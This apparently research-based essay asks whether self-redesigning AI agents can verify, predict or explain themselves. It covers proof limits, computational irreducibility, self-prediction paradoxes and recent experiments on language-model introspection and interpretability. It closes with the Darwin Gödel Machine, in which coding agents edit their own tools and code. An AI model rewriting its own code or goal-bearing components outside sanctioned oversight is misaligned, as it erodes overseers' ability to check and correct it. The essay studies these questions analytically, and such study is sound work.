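An agent can still prove a great deal about its parts. If the chess program belonged to a larger agent that could reason about programs, the agent could prove that the checkmate routine never reports a false checkmate. It could also prove that a successor's proof checker accepts only proofs that follow the rules, or that the successor never writes outside its own memory. But it could not prove that the rules themselves never lead to a falsehood.

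Even if an agent could prove its own consistency, we could not tell from that alone whether its reasoning was consistent. In standard logic, an inconsistent system can prove every statement, including the statement that it is consistent.

People make plans that their future selves will have to carry out, train their replacements at work and sometimes change their minds about how to reason, although none of them has proved that human reasoning is sound. They also make mistakes even when they are trying to be rigorous. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it until another mathematician, Percy Heawood, found a flaw in 1890. The undetected error did not undermine the rest of mathematics.

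An agent that redesigned itself many times would have to be more careful than one that did so once, because small risks add up. If each redesign had a 1 in 1,000 chance of corrupting its goal, the agent would have about a 63 per cent chance of losing the goal over 1,000 redesigns. But if it took enough extra care each time to halve the risk, the total risk would stay below 2 in 1,000 however many times it redesigned itself. It would need good evidence of how likely each change was to go wrong, which could come from tests, proofs about parts of the design and checks by other agents.

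Competition would probably favour agents that accepted such evidence. A rival that insisted on a complete proof would have to reject useful improvements. If it applied the rule strictly, it could not even approve a plan to keep running unchanged.

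## Computational irreducibility and predicting one's own behaviour

An agent can have good evidence that its reasoning is sound without knowing what it will conclude. Some writers think no agent can know its conclusions in advance. In their view, thinking is one of many processes that have no shortcut, so the only way to learn the result is to go through the steps.

### Processes with and without shortcuts

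If today is Monday, you could find out what day it will be in a million days by counting one day at a time. It is much quicker to divide a million by seven, which leaves a remainder of 1, so the day will be Tuesday. A process is computationally irreducible if it has no such shortcut, meaning that no method gives its state after t steps in far fewer than t steps.

Wolfram developed this idea by studying cellular automata. The simplest ones consist of a row of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, each cell's new value depends on its own old value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight patterns, from 000 to 111, and a rule assigns a new value to each pattern, so there are 2^8, or 256, possible rules.

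Under the rule that Wolfram numbered 110, a cell becomes 0 if the three-cell pattern centred on it is 000, 100 or 111, and otherwise becomes 1. A single 1 among 0s grows to 11, then 111, 1101 and 11111. More complicated starting rows produce shapes that drift and collide, and nobody knows a quick general way to work out where they will be after a million steps.

The phrase "far fewer" is hard to make exact. The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld point out in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* that it is not always clear how to compare running times on different machines. Irreducible systems can also allow limited savings. Under Rule 110, many sequences of cells can appear only near the start. So after the first 21 steps, a program that handles the row in blocks of 21 cells needs only about 3 per cent of its full table of results, but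 it still has to work through the history.

### Theorems and a conjecture

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. Syrakos (2024) observes in *Free will and the paradox of predictability* that this is a question about unlimited time. Anyone can find out what a program does in its first trillion steps by running it that far, and Turing's theorem does not rule out a faster way.

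The time hierarchy theorem comes closer. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that computers can solve more problems if they have enough extra time. For inputs of length n, for example, there are problems that a program can solve in about n³ steps but that no program can always solve in n² steps.

Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 is universal, meaning it can carry out any computation given the right starting row. It can therefore solve the hard problems of the time hierarchy theorem, and Turlough Neary and Damien Woods showed in 2006 that it does so without too much slowdown. So no method can drastically shorten the work for every starting row. Particular rows can still have shortcuts. For example, a row of 0s never changes.

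From numerical experiments, Wolfram hypothesised that most automata that look complex are irreducible, and he argued that irreducible processes are abundant in nature. But a complex appearance is weak evidence of irreducibility. Under Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its neighbours is 1, and from a random start the pattern looks random. Yet a cell's state after 1,024 steps can be found without simulating each step, because it is 1 if exactly one of the two cells 1,024 places to its left and right was 1 at the start. Israeli and Goldenfeld knew of a proof of irreducibility for only one of the 256 elementary rules, Rule 110, and nobody has proved that a brain or a trained network is irreducible.

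### Why prediction is no quicker than decision

In *A Turing test for free will*, the physicist Lloyd (2013) applies the time hierarchy theorem to decisions. He considers numbered "deciders" that answer yes or no to numbered problems within a time limit. Failure to answer in time counts as no.

1. Suppose some method could predict, within the same time limit, how any decider will answer any problem.
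2. Someone could then build a contrary decider. Given problem k, it predicts how decider k would answer problem k, and gives the opposite answer.
3. This takes hardly any longer than the prediction, so the contrary decider is on the list too. Suppose it is decider 700.
4. On problem 700, it predicts its own answer and then gives the opposite one, so the prediction is wrong.

No such method exists, but if the deciders have T steps, a slower method can work out the contrary decider's answers in a number of steps proportional to T².

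Lloyd concludes that simulating yourself is less efficient than being yourself. This is true of general methods, which must be slow on some decisions, but many particular decisions are easy to predict. In one of his own examples, he would study the menu at a Santa Fe restaurant for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then always order the same half plate of chile rellenos, as his wife knew he would. An agent could make similar predictions about itself from a record of its past choices. Lloyd also accepts that better prediction methods can fail less and less often, though their failure rate never reaches zero.

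If a self-improving agent found a faster way to predict its own decisions, it would have good reason to use that method to make them from then on. Once it did, it would again have no quicker way to learn what it was going to decide.

Lloyd's argument does not rule out self-explanation. He imagines an operating system that can report which algorithms it uses to allocate a computer's memory, but has to run them to determine their results.

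### Agents that defy predictions

Lloyd's contrary decider comes from an older debate about free will. In 1950 the philosopher Karl Popper argued that a machine could not fully predict its own future even if physics left nothing to chance. *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) distinguishes three arguments in Popper's paper. Two resemble the containment argument, since they hold that a predictor cannot describe its own act of description or store enough information about itself. The third uses Gödel's theorem to argue that a computer cannot tell now whether it will later be able to answer a certain question about the consistency of the information it will have by then.

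Rummens and Cuypers reply that a better predictor could respond to mathematical questions with an error message, which would be easy to predict. This defeats Popper's example, but the predictor becomes predictable by losing the ability to answer those questions.

Their own version needs no mathematics. A predictor must write down 0 or 1 to predict which number a machine will print. The machine reads the prediction and prints the other number. A correct prediction P would have to satisfy P = not-P, so no predictor can succeed, however much it knows or however fast it calculates. An observer who does not reveal a prediction can still be right, because if the predictor is going to write 0, the observer can foresee that the machine will print 1.

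Takács thinks the paradox shows that determinism contradicts itself. The example of the silent observer answers this well because everything in the story remains determined and predictable from outside. Syrakos concludes that the paradox shows only that nobody can predict an event while acting to make the prediction false.

An agent predicting itself cannot be a silent observer, because it cannot keep the prediction secret from itself. The neuroscientist Donald MacKay argued in 1960 that people's choices are in a sense undetermined until they make them, even if their brains are as mechanical as clockwork. He counted a prediction as true only if it would hold whether or not the person learned of it and believed it. Rummens and Cuypers rightly reject this as an account of truth, since a silent observer's prediction can be true even if revealing it would have made it false. But an agent predicting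 itself needs a forecast that remains correct once the agent believes it, which is close to what MacKay required.

Such forecasts are fairly common. A yes-or-no choice can depend on the agent's own forecast in four ways:

| What the agent does | Forecasts that come true |
|---|---|
| Chooses yes whatever the forecast | Yes |
| Chooses no whatever the forecast | No |
| Does what the forecast indicates | Either |
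| Does the opposite | Neither |

Rummens and Cuypers think a forecast of this kind will generally have no solution, but here only the last row lacks one. If there are n options, the share of possible response patterns for which no forecast comes true is (1 − 1/n)^n. This share is a quarter for two options and rises towards 37 per cent as options are added. Real agents probably face such cases less often, because most of their choices do not depend on a forecast at all.

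The philosopher Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that a contrary agent could also defeat statistical predictions. If the forecast is that it will choose from the first half of its options r per cent of the time, it does so 100 − r per cent of the time. But a forecast of 50 per cent would come true. Scriven also accepted that we could find out afterwards what caused the agent's choice, so even a contrary agent might be able to explain its decisions.

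An agent can escape this paradox if it doesn't want to defy its own forecasts. It would still face Lloyd's limit, because being willing to follow a forecast doesn't make it think any faster.

### Ganguly's two horizons

Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, combines limits from logic with limits from chaos. In a chaotic system, a small error ε in measuring the starting state grows exponentially at some rate λ. If δ is the largest error the predictor can tolerate and C is a constant, its predictions fail after a time

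T = (1/λ) log(δ/Cε).

Suppose the error in a prediction doubles every day and starts at a millionth of the largest tolerable size. The prediction then fails after about 20 days. Measurements a thousand times as precise would add only about ten days. AI Impacts gives the weather as a real example, since detailed forecasts become useless after about ten days.

Ganguly's main proposition is that no consistent reasoning system can compute, for arbitrary chaotic environments, how long its own predictions will stay accurate. Ganguly only sketches the proof. The system would have to check whether its error stays tolerable at every future time, a task Ganguly connects with the halting problem. Ganguly also invokes Gödel's second theorem to argue that a system whose model of the world includes its own reasoning cannot be sure of verifying all such claims about its accuracy.

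The sketch does not prove the proposition. A proof from the halting problem would have to turn any program into an environment whose horizon reveals whether that program stops, and Ganguly does not do this. The formula for T also weakens the argument. If errors grow at least as fast as the formula assumes and the agent knows the constants, its predictions must fail by a known time, so it does not have to keep checking forever. Gödel's theorem does not complete the proof, because an agent that cannot prove its own consistency may still prove a particular claim about its errors.

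One could try to repair the proof by considering environments that contain a computer and become unpredictable if its program stops. No method could then find the horizon in every case, but this result would restate Turing's theorem and depend little on chaos. Ganguly claims no new results about incompleteness or chaos, only an account of what they imply together. The proposition adds nothing to what the classical results show about self-prediction.

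### Wolfram on trained networks

In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Wolfram applies his idea of computational irreducibility to machine learning. He replaces neural networks with minimal models made of simple rules and finds that even these can learn. On his account, training draws on the complex behaviour that simple rules naturally produce and keeps whatever happens to suit the task, rather than building a carefully engineered mechanism. He therefore thinks that some of machine learning's successes may resist explanation, and that the field may never have a simple unifying theory.

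If he is right, the limit applies to explaining one's own behaviour as well as predicting it. When a circuit gives the right answers only because a long, irreducible computation happens to produce them, no shorter account will reproduce all its answers.

But a useful network must also handle examples that were not in its training data, which it could hardly do unless its behaviour followed some regularity that the examples share. An explanation could at least describe that regularity. Wolfram's models are also much simpler than the leading networks, so they cannot show how much of a real network has a simple explanation, and measurements on the networks themselves are better evidence.

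Wolfram thinks an irreducible system is still partly predictable. New Savanna's *Computational irreducibility and the limits to AI* (2024) quotes an essay in which he writes that every irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility". These are aspects of the system that one can work out with limited effort, and he thinks science concentrates on them.

### Coarse descriptions

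Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, searched for predictable aspects of the 256 simplest cellular automata. They divided the row of cells into blocks, summarised each block as a single cell, and looked for a new rule that the summary would follow. Running the old rule and then summarising had to give exactly the same result as running the new rule on the summary.

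Rule 146, for example, looks random in detail. But replacing each block of three cells with a 1 if all three are 1, and with a 0 otherwise, gives a summary that follows Rule 128, under which a cell stays 1 only if both its neighbours are also 1. Every run of 1s in the summary therefore loses a cell from each end at each step, so a run of 100 disappears in 50 steps. Anyone can predict this without following the details of Rule 146.

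Israeli and Goldenfeld found a summary for 240 of the 256 rules. The other 16 are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, and the versions of them that swap left with right, 0 with 1, or both. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspect that a search with more computing power would find summaries for these too.

Many of the 240 automata were simple to begin with, so this result does not show that 240 unpredictable automata are predictable. A summary can also be almost as complicated as the original. One summary of Rule 110 only reduces the 64 possible blocks of six cells to 63 symbols.

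Rule 110 has a predictable summary, but it is trivial. The rule never produces the sequence 01010, so that sequence can appear only in the starting row. A summary that records only whether each block is 01010 therefore records "no" for every block after that row. The longer paper describes a better example, a universal automaton with 14 symbols. Its summary picks out three kinds of structure that persist unchanged amid more complicated activity. However, this result depends on how the physicists completed a rule that its inventors had left partly unspecified.

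These examples show that an irreducible system can have predictable features, but the features an agent cares about may not be among them. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that an observer can choose only from the summaries a system allows. An agent might be able to predict how much memory it will use next week, but not whether it will still have the same goal. AI Impacts raises a similar problem for models of the brain. If single neurons behave chaotically, a simplified model of a neuron may not be accurate enough to predict what the larger brain does.

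### Predictable designs and predictable results

An engineer can avoid some of these difficulties by building something simple. Lloyd's example is a thermostat, which has only two internal states, "too cold" and "OK". It is too simple to model itself, but a person can predict it completely.

A complex agent could include simple parts that the rest of it can predict. Suppose it has a payment system that rejects any purchase over $1,000. The agent may not know what it will buy next month, but if the check works and can't be bypassed, the agent knows that no single purchase will cost more than $1,000.

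An agent that made every decision so simply would lose much of its skill, and rivals could exploit it. Scriven notes that in cards and business, it can matter more to surprise an opponent than to choose the option that would otherwise be best. An agent with n options can then choose at random, leaving the opponent a 1 in n chance of guessing correctly. A poker program that deliberately randomises its bluffs, so that it bluffs in one suitable hand out of five, can report that rate exactly but not whether it will bluff in the next such hand.

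A skilled agent can also predict results without predicting the actions that lead to them. Arbital uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for our state of mind when we think about a sufficiently intelligent agent. We become less sure of what it will do but more sure of the outcome. Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky cannot predict the turns, but he is confident enough of arriving to get into the car. The friend could be equally confident of arriving before choosing a route.

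This kind of confidence depends on knowing the agent's goal and on the agent being good enough to achieve it. If Deep Blue played against a copy of itself, the two could not both be right to expect a win. Someone who knows the destination can also infer little about side effects, such as whether the driver will break the speed limit on the way.

### How much prediction self-redesign needs

An agent cannot foresee all its own decisions exactly, however capable it becomes. As with the chess program, a faster processor would speed up the agent's decisions as much as its predictions of them, so the limit moves as the agent gets faster.

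The limit concerns how long a prediction takes, so an agent can get around it by starting early. It could run a copy of itself through a simulated emergency today to learn what it would do in a real one next month. The rehearsal would take as long as the real decision but would finish weeks earlier. The result would be reliable only if the simulation were realistic and the agent did not change in the meantime, for instance by learning from the rehearsal.

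To redesign itself, an agent mostly needs to know how it tends to behave. A chess programmer who changes the value a program assigns to a bishop wants to know which version wins more games, and does not need to predict the moves. Similarly, an agent could test a redesigned version of itself on 10,000 independent tasks. If the new version never abandoned its goal, the agent could be 95 per cent confident that it would do so in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 tasks of the same kind. The test would provide little evidence about its behaviour on other kinds of task.

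An agent's tendencies are not enough to show that it will never do something. Syrakos imagines simulating the body of an immortal man who works like a machine, to find out whether he will ever commit murder. If he has not done so after 1,000 simulated years, he might still do so in year 1,001. An agent would have the same difficulty using a simulation to show that its successor would never abandon its goal. A proof could sometimes settle the matter, for example if the successor could not write to the memory that stored the goal, but no general method provides such proofs for every design.

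## What current AI systems can tell about themselves

Experiments on existing systems provide some evidence about how well a trained network could explain itself, a question that the theorems about proof and prediction do not settle. If more capable systems already understand more of their own workings, the limit on self-explanation may be removable. A system could gain this understanding by introspection, which means reporting its internal states directly, or by studying its own weights from outside, as an interpretability researcher would.

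Simply asking a model about itself reveals little. Language models learn from text in which people describe their thoughts, so they can describe an inner life convincingly whether or not the description is true. Researchers therefore ask about facts they can check and that the model could not have learned from its training text.

### Whether a model knows itself better than another model does

A model with inside knowledge should predict its own behaviour better than a different model that has studied the same behaviour. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested this by asking models about their answers to hypothetical prompts, such as what the second character would be, or whether they would choose the option that brought more wealth. They then gave the model each prompt in a separate conversation and compared its answer with its prediction. At first, models did about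 as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned the models, training them further on examples of their own behaviour. After about 30,000 such examples, GPT-4o's accuracy on new material rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent.

A version of Llama with 70 billion weights, trained in this way, predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it, although GPT-4o was generally stronger and had trained on the same examples of Llama's behaviour. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour with further training, its predictions changed to match, even though the new training included no predictions.

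Models did badly when asked to predict something about a long answer of their own, such as a story. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may predict itself by working out its answer internally and then inspecting it. This would fit Lloyd's argument that predicting a decision is generally no quicker than making it. A network produces text in many passes, roughly one for each word, and the models had to make their predictions without writing out any reasoning first, so they might have had enough computation to work out a one-word answer but not a story.

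*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) found no evidence that language models have special access to their own knowledge of language. A language model assigns a probability to every sentence, so the researchers could check which of two sentences a model rated more likely and compare that with its answer when asked which was better English. Across 21 open models, whose weights anyone can download, a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a near twin, such as the same design trained from a different random start. The more alike two models were, the better one's answers matched the other's probabilities.

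The two results are compatible. Song and colleagues gave their models no practice, and the models in the earlier study also failed without it. Llama's advantage over GPT-4o in predicting itself might partly reflect the fact that the two models are very different. If models predict themselves by simulation, a very similar model should do almost as well, because it would run almost the same computation.

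In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues propose that a process should count as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. By that standard, a model that simulates itself is not introspecting if a third party with a copy of its weights could run the same simulation. The model could still use the knowledge to redesign itself, but it would have no advantage over the third party.

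### Planting a thought

Researchers can also change a model's internal state and test whether it can detect the change. As a network processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. Some patterns in these numbers represent concepts. In concept injection, researchers add one of these patterns to the activations, so they know which state the model should report.

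Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tried this on Anthropic's Claude models. For the concept of bread, the experiment works like this:

1. Record the activations when the model reads "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average for other words. The remainder is the pattern for bread.
2. Tell the model that researchers can inject thoughts into its network, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
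3. In some trials, add the bread pattern to the activations at one layer while the model answers.
4. Count a success only if the model gives a coherent answer, names the concept, and reports the injection before it mentions the word.

Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best injection layer and strength. The publicly released Claude models gave essentially no false alarms, with none in 100 trials without an injection. Injections did not make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards yes does not explain the result.

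In one odd failure, the model denied noticing anything after an injection of "ocean", then remarked that the ocean was calm. Very strong injections could take over the reply, so that a model injected with "vegetables" said that fruit and vegetables were good for it. The model also did better when it knew what to look for. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injection.

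In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Opus 4.1's reply. In the next turn, the model tended to call the word an accident. But if Lindsey also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations from just before that reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. The model apparently judged whether it had intended the word by checking its earlier activations, so altering them could make its answer wrong.

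### How models notice an injection

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how the open model Gemma 3 27B detects injections. Features that the paper calls gates normally push the model to answer no. Features in earlier layers respond to the injected pattern and suppress the gates. Different concepts trigger different early features, which act on a common set of gates. Naming the concept depends on largely separate mechanisms in later layers.

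Gemma can detect more than it normally reports. The researchers suspected that training a model to refuse certain requests also teaches it to deny having thoughts. When they removed the pattern of activations behind refusals, the share of injections Gemma reported rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, and its false alarm rate rose from zero to 7.3 per cent. In another test, a small trained adjustment raised detection by 75 percentage points without increasing false alarms.

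*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used a task that is easier to score. The prompt contains ten labelled words, and the researchers inject a concept at one of them or nowhere. The model must name the position or answer "none". Only its first output counts, so it cannot pick up clues from its own reply. Three small open models named the right position in 44 to 66 per cent of trials on average, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. When nothing was injected, they wrongly named a position in 11 to 37 per cent of trials. The researchers had kept only the concepts that each model located best, so accuracy on randomly chosen concepts would probably be lower.

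The models' attention heads move information from one place in the text to another. In this task, groups of 32 heads affect whether the model reports a change at all, and one or two heads in a later layer help select the position it reports. When the researchers redirected these later heads to another position, that position became the model's most frequent answer.

### An alarm with little content

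A smoke alarm detects smoke without knowing what is burning. Some critics think that models detect injections in much the same way.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen and Llama. Both models often detected an injection but named the wrong concept. The wrong guesses had no clear connection to the injected concept. "Apple" made up 74.8 per cent of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses and 21.3 per cent of Llama's.

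| Model | Noticed an injection | Noticed and named it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | at least 20% | about 20% | 0 in 100 trials |
| Qwen3 235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 in 30 trials |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 in 50 trials |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B without its refusal pattern | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

These figures are only roughly comparable. Those for Qwen and Llama exclude incoherent answers, and each comes from the layer where it was highest.

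Lederman and Mahowald argue that detecting an injected pattern and naming its concept are separate. The pattern makes a model more likely to mention the concept, so a model that has detected something odd may name the right concept simply because that word is the most likely one to produce. In one test, inserting the concept word into the conversation before asking the question improved naming more than detection in both models. Lindsey's rule that the model must report the injection before mentioning the word does not exclude their explanation, because the model could detect something odd first and be pushed towards the word afterwards.

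Injections also produced some false claims. In 29 per cent of trials at one setting, Qwen reported feeling that it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so a tendency to make false claims does not explain all of those reports.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that models' reports of injected concepts respond specifically to internal changes. In some trials they left the activations alone and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had done well on Lindsey's version of the test, often classified these trials as injections. Even with "text manipulation" as a third answer, the models could not reliably tell prompt manipulation from injection. Outsiders cannot run this test on the Claude model that Lindsey used. Claude may do better, because Lindsey found that Claude models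 could copy a sentence correctly while also reporting an unrelated word injected over it.

Singh and colleagues also think that accurate reports do not prove introspection in a strong sense. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations became unusually large. Its reports would be accurate and would depend on an internal state, but nothing in the system would represent that state as its own. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal change counts as introspection if the report depends on the change through internal processing and does not merely translate it into words. An agent that wants to redesign itself has a more practical problem, because it could detect that something inside it is wrong without knowing how to improve it.

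Some accurate reports may also be about facts that are unusually easy to find. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered one of nine sentences inside the open model OLMo 3 32B and asked the model which one. They trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to identify the altered sentence from the model's activations. Early in the model's training, the probe was right 98.3 per cent of the time, while the model was right 11.1 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. In the released version, the probe scored 99.1 per cent and the model 89.6 per cent.

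The model had learned to report a change that was easy to detect in its activations almost from the start. The injected pattern was four times as large as a typical activation, and the probe beat chance even in untrained networks with random weights. When the researchers made the change a few layers later, the released model found only 37.7 per cent of the altered sentences. Success on the easier version therefore does not show that a model can report subtler facts about its thinking.

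### Whether introspection rises with capability

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models Lindsey tested, performed best, but performance did not closely follow capability among the other Claude models. Llama 405B is larger than Qwen 235B but detected fewer injections.

Training seems to matter at least as much. Models that had learned only to predict text could not distinguish trials with injections from trials without them. In OLMo, which has published versions from each stage of training, the ability first appeared after a stage in which the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers. Opus 4 and 4.1 may owe some of their lead to the way Anthropic trained them.

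Small models often do badly at introspection without special training. Emilio Ferrara's *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) tested three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Their answers would pick out the altered run from a pair, one altered and one not, about 50.4 per cent of the time, when chance is 50. But Ely Hahami, Ishaan Sinha and Lavik Jain found in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) that small models can learn to locate changes to their own activations.

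The clearest evidence that size affects how well models can describe themselves comes from *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026). They trained models to make choices for 100 invented characters, such as which washing machine Gregor Samsa would buy. Each character gave a weight to each of five attributes, such as noise and price, but the models saw only the correct choices, never the weights. Models of every size, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, learned to choose well. Only the largest began to describe accurately the preferences it had learned. Two of the smaller models tended to describe preferences opposite to those their choices showed.

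The largest model learned to act on the preferences well before it could report them. Partway through one training run, the preferences revealed by its choices correlated at 0.82 with the characters' true preferences, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. Later the correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report.

The accuracy of these reports depended on which layers the researchers trained as well as on the model's size. A model with 14 billion weights reported its preferences much better when training could change only its earlier layers. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model can describe what it has learned if the knowledge is stored early enough in the network for its existing language machinery to use. If they are right, developers could remove some limits on self-explanation by changing where a model stores what it learns.

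Training can also give models access to facts about themselves that they would not otherwise learn. In many recent models, each layer contains many small networks called experts and sends each word to only a few of them. Ordinary training never shows a model which experts it used. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, trained models to report this, in one case by choosing among 256 possible answers. The models also learned to report other facts, such as how uncertain they had been about the next word, and they kept their other abilities. But a model that can report which expert handled a word may still not know what that expert does.

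### Reading the parts from outside

A model without any introspection could still study a copy of its own weights. It would naturally start with neurons, each of which combines many inputs into one number and passes it on. Researchers long believed that most neurons mixed unrelated concepts, so they trained separate networks called sparse autoencoders to split activations into cleaner features. These tools can mislead, because common measures of their quality do not always distinguish features a network has learned from patterns in a random network.

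*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that neurons are easier to read than researchers thought. Neurons gave as sparse a description of a model's computation as sparse autoencoders did, and the team traced circuits directly through the neurons.

This result helps the case for self-explanation, because an AI reading its own weights could work with its existing neurons, without first training a separate network to split up its activations. But knowing what each neuron does is far from knowing how the whole network works. Suppose a decision depends on a chain of 20 neurons. If 90 per cent of neurons have a clear function and the unclear ones are scattered at random, only about 12 per cent of such chains contain no unclear neurons.

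Researchers have closely studied how Gemma detects injected concepts, but they cannot yet fully explain it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* uses the activity of 4,500 features to predict how often Gemma will notice each concept. The features account for only 62 per cent of the variation between concepts, even though Gemma's answer is just yes or no.

The effect of one part can also depend on another. Zou and colleagues knew which heads carried the position of an injection. But when they reset the 32 heads that control whether the model reports a change, supplying the position did not fully restore its reports. An agent that tried to improve its reports by strengthening the position heads might achieve little if it did not know about the other 32.

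### AI systems as their own interpreters

Language models already do some routine interpretability work, such as describing what kind of text activates a feature. Li, Guo and colleagues tested whether a model describes its own features better than other models do (*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, 2025). They fine-tuned several models to read a feature from inside Llama 3.1 8B and describe it, for example as "city names". An AI judge scored how closely each description matched the feature's existing label.

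| Model describing the features of Llama 3.1 8B | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, without fine-tuning | 40.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, a close relative | 77.0 |
| Qwen3 8B, from another family | 70.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with a converter trained in advance | 74.1 |

The converter translated the smaller model's activations into the larger model's format, which removed most of the larger model's disadvantage on this test. The close relative did not need a converter. A model's advantage in explaining itself therefore seems to come largely from sharing a format with what it explains. When the test used whole activations instead of single features, the larger model remained well behind even with the converter.

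A second measure tests how well a description predicts when a feature will be active. On this measure, Llama's descriptions of its own features scored slightly higher than the labels that existing tools had produced, even though the models had learned from those labels.

Li and colleagues also tested a limited form of change-prediction. They replaced part of a model's activations for a sentence about Paris with activations from an otherwise identical sentence about Rome, and trained models to predict how the output would change. Models again tended to do best at predicting themselves. Each model was explaining an earlier version of itself, though, because fine-tuning had changed its weights but not those of the copy being studied.

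### The difficulty of finding circuits

A circuit is a set of parts that together produce some behaviour. Zou and colleagues chose 32 of the 128 attention heads in four layers of a Llama model. There are about 10^30 possible combinations, too many to try, so they used a form of gradient descent to find a set with a strong effect. The set they found worked better than random sets of the same size, but that does not prove it is the best set or the whole mechanism.

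Complexity theory helps explain why researchers rely on such shortcuts. In a network whose inputs are each on or off, one neuron can detect that two inputs are both on, another that at least one is on, and another that an input is off. With enough of these neurons, a network can check any proposed solution to a logic puzzle and answer yes if it is correct. A very simple explanation of this network would be that it always answers no, which is right only if the puzzle has no solution. A method that could check this explanation for every network could therefore determine whether any given puzzle of this kind has a solution, and nobody knows how to do that quickly in all cases. With 300 inputs, trying every combination would take about 10^90 runs.

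In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved that many of the questions interpretability researchers ask are intractable for simple networks, and that accepting approximate answers often does not help. Efficient methods exist for some more modest questions.

These results assume, as most computer scientists do, that certain standard problems have no fast general solution. They also concern the hardest cases, so a particular trained network may be much easier to analyse, as with computational irreducibility. In the worst case, the analysis is as hard for the network itself as for an outsider, and extra speed helps very little. If the only method is to try every combination of parts, a computer twice as fast can handle only one more part in the same time.

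### Evidence about more capable systems

The successes in these experiments are better evidence about future systems than the failures are. A single network that accurately reports its learned preferences shows that trained networks can do so. A failure may reflect only how the model was trained or questioned, as with the injections that Gemma reported only after it lost its refusal pattern. None of the introspection failures looks like a permanent limit.

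But the successes concern small facts, such as an injected word or the weight of one preference. A far more capable system would probably have many more facts to learn about itself. The experiment with invented characters tested models of every size on the same five attributes, so the largest model's success shows greater skill at a fixed task, but not whether that skill keeps up as models have more to learn about themselves. To find out, researchers would have to measure what share of its own behaviour each model can explain, and how that share changes with size.

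The share of its features that a model can explain could fall even as the number it can explain grows. Suppose a model can explain 50,000 of its 100,000 features, and a successor can explain 250,000 of a million. The successor can explain five times as many features, but the share has dropped from a half to a quarter. Self-understanding also requires working out how the features work together. Predicting how one temporary change will affect one sentence is much easier than predicting how a permanent change to the weights will affect everything the system does afterwards.

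## Self-redesign without self-understanding

Evolution and gradient descent produced the most capable minds so far without any understanding, which suggests that an agent may not need to understand itself to rebuild itself. Optimists and sceptics both assume that it does. Optimists expect a capable agent to understand itself and therefore be able to rebuild itself, while sceptics such as Yampolskiy doubt that it will have the understanding it needs.

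Evolution makes random changes and keeps those whose carriers leave more offspring. Gradient descent uses a little more information, since it calculates which way to shift each weight. This calculation predicts the effect of a change, but it works only for tiny changes and doesn't explain what the weight is for. Even so, gradient descent can produce a system that writes programs.

An agent could improve itself in a similar way by proposing changes, testing them and keeping the ones that help. It would need good proposals and a reliable test, but it might not need to understand how it works.

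### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine changes its own code only after proving that the change is worthwhile. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test. Each of its coding agents is a language model plus a Python program that supplies the model's tools and instructions. An agent can edit its Python program, including the tools it uses for editing, but not the model's weights.

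A run starts with one simple agent, which can run commands and edit files. The system then repeats this cycle 80 times:

1. It picks an agent from an archive. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. The chosen agent reads the logs of its own attempts at test problems, proposes a new feature for itself and adds it to its code, which creates a new agent.
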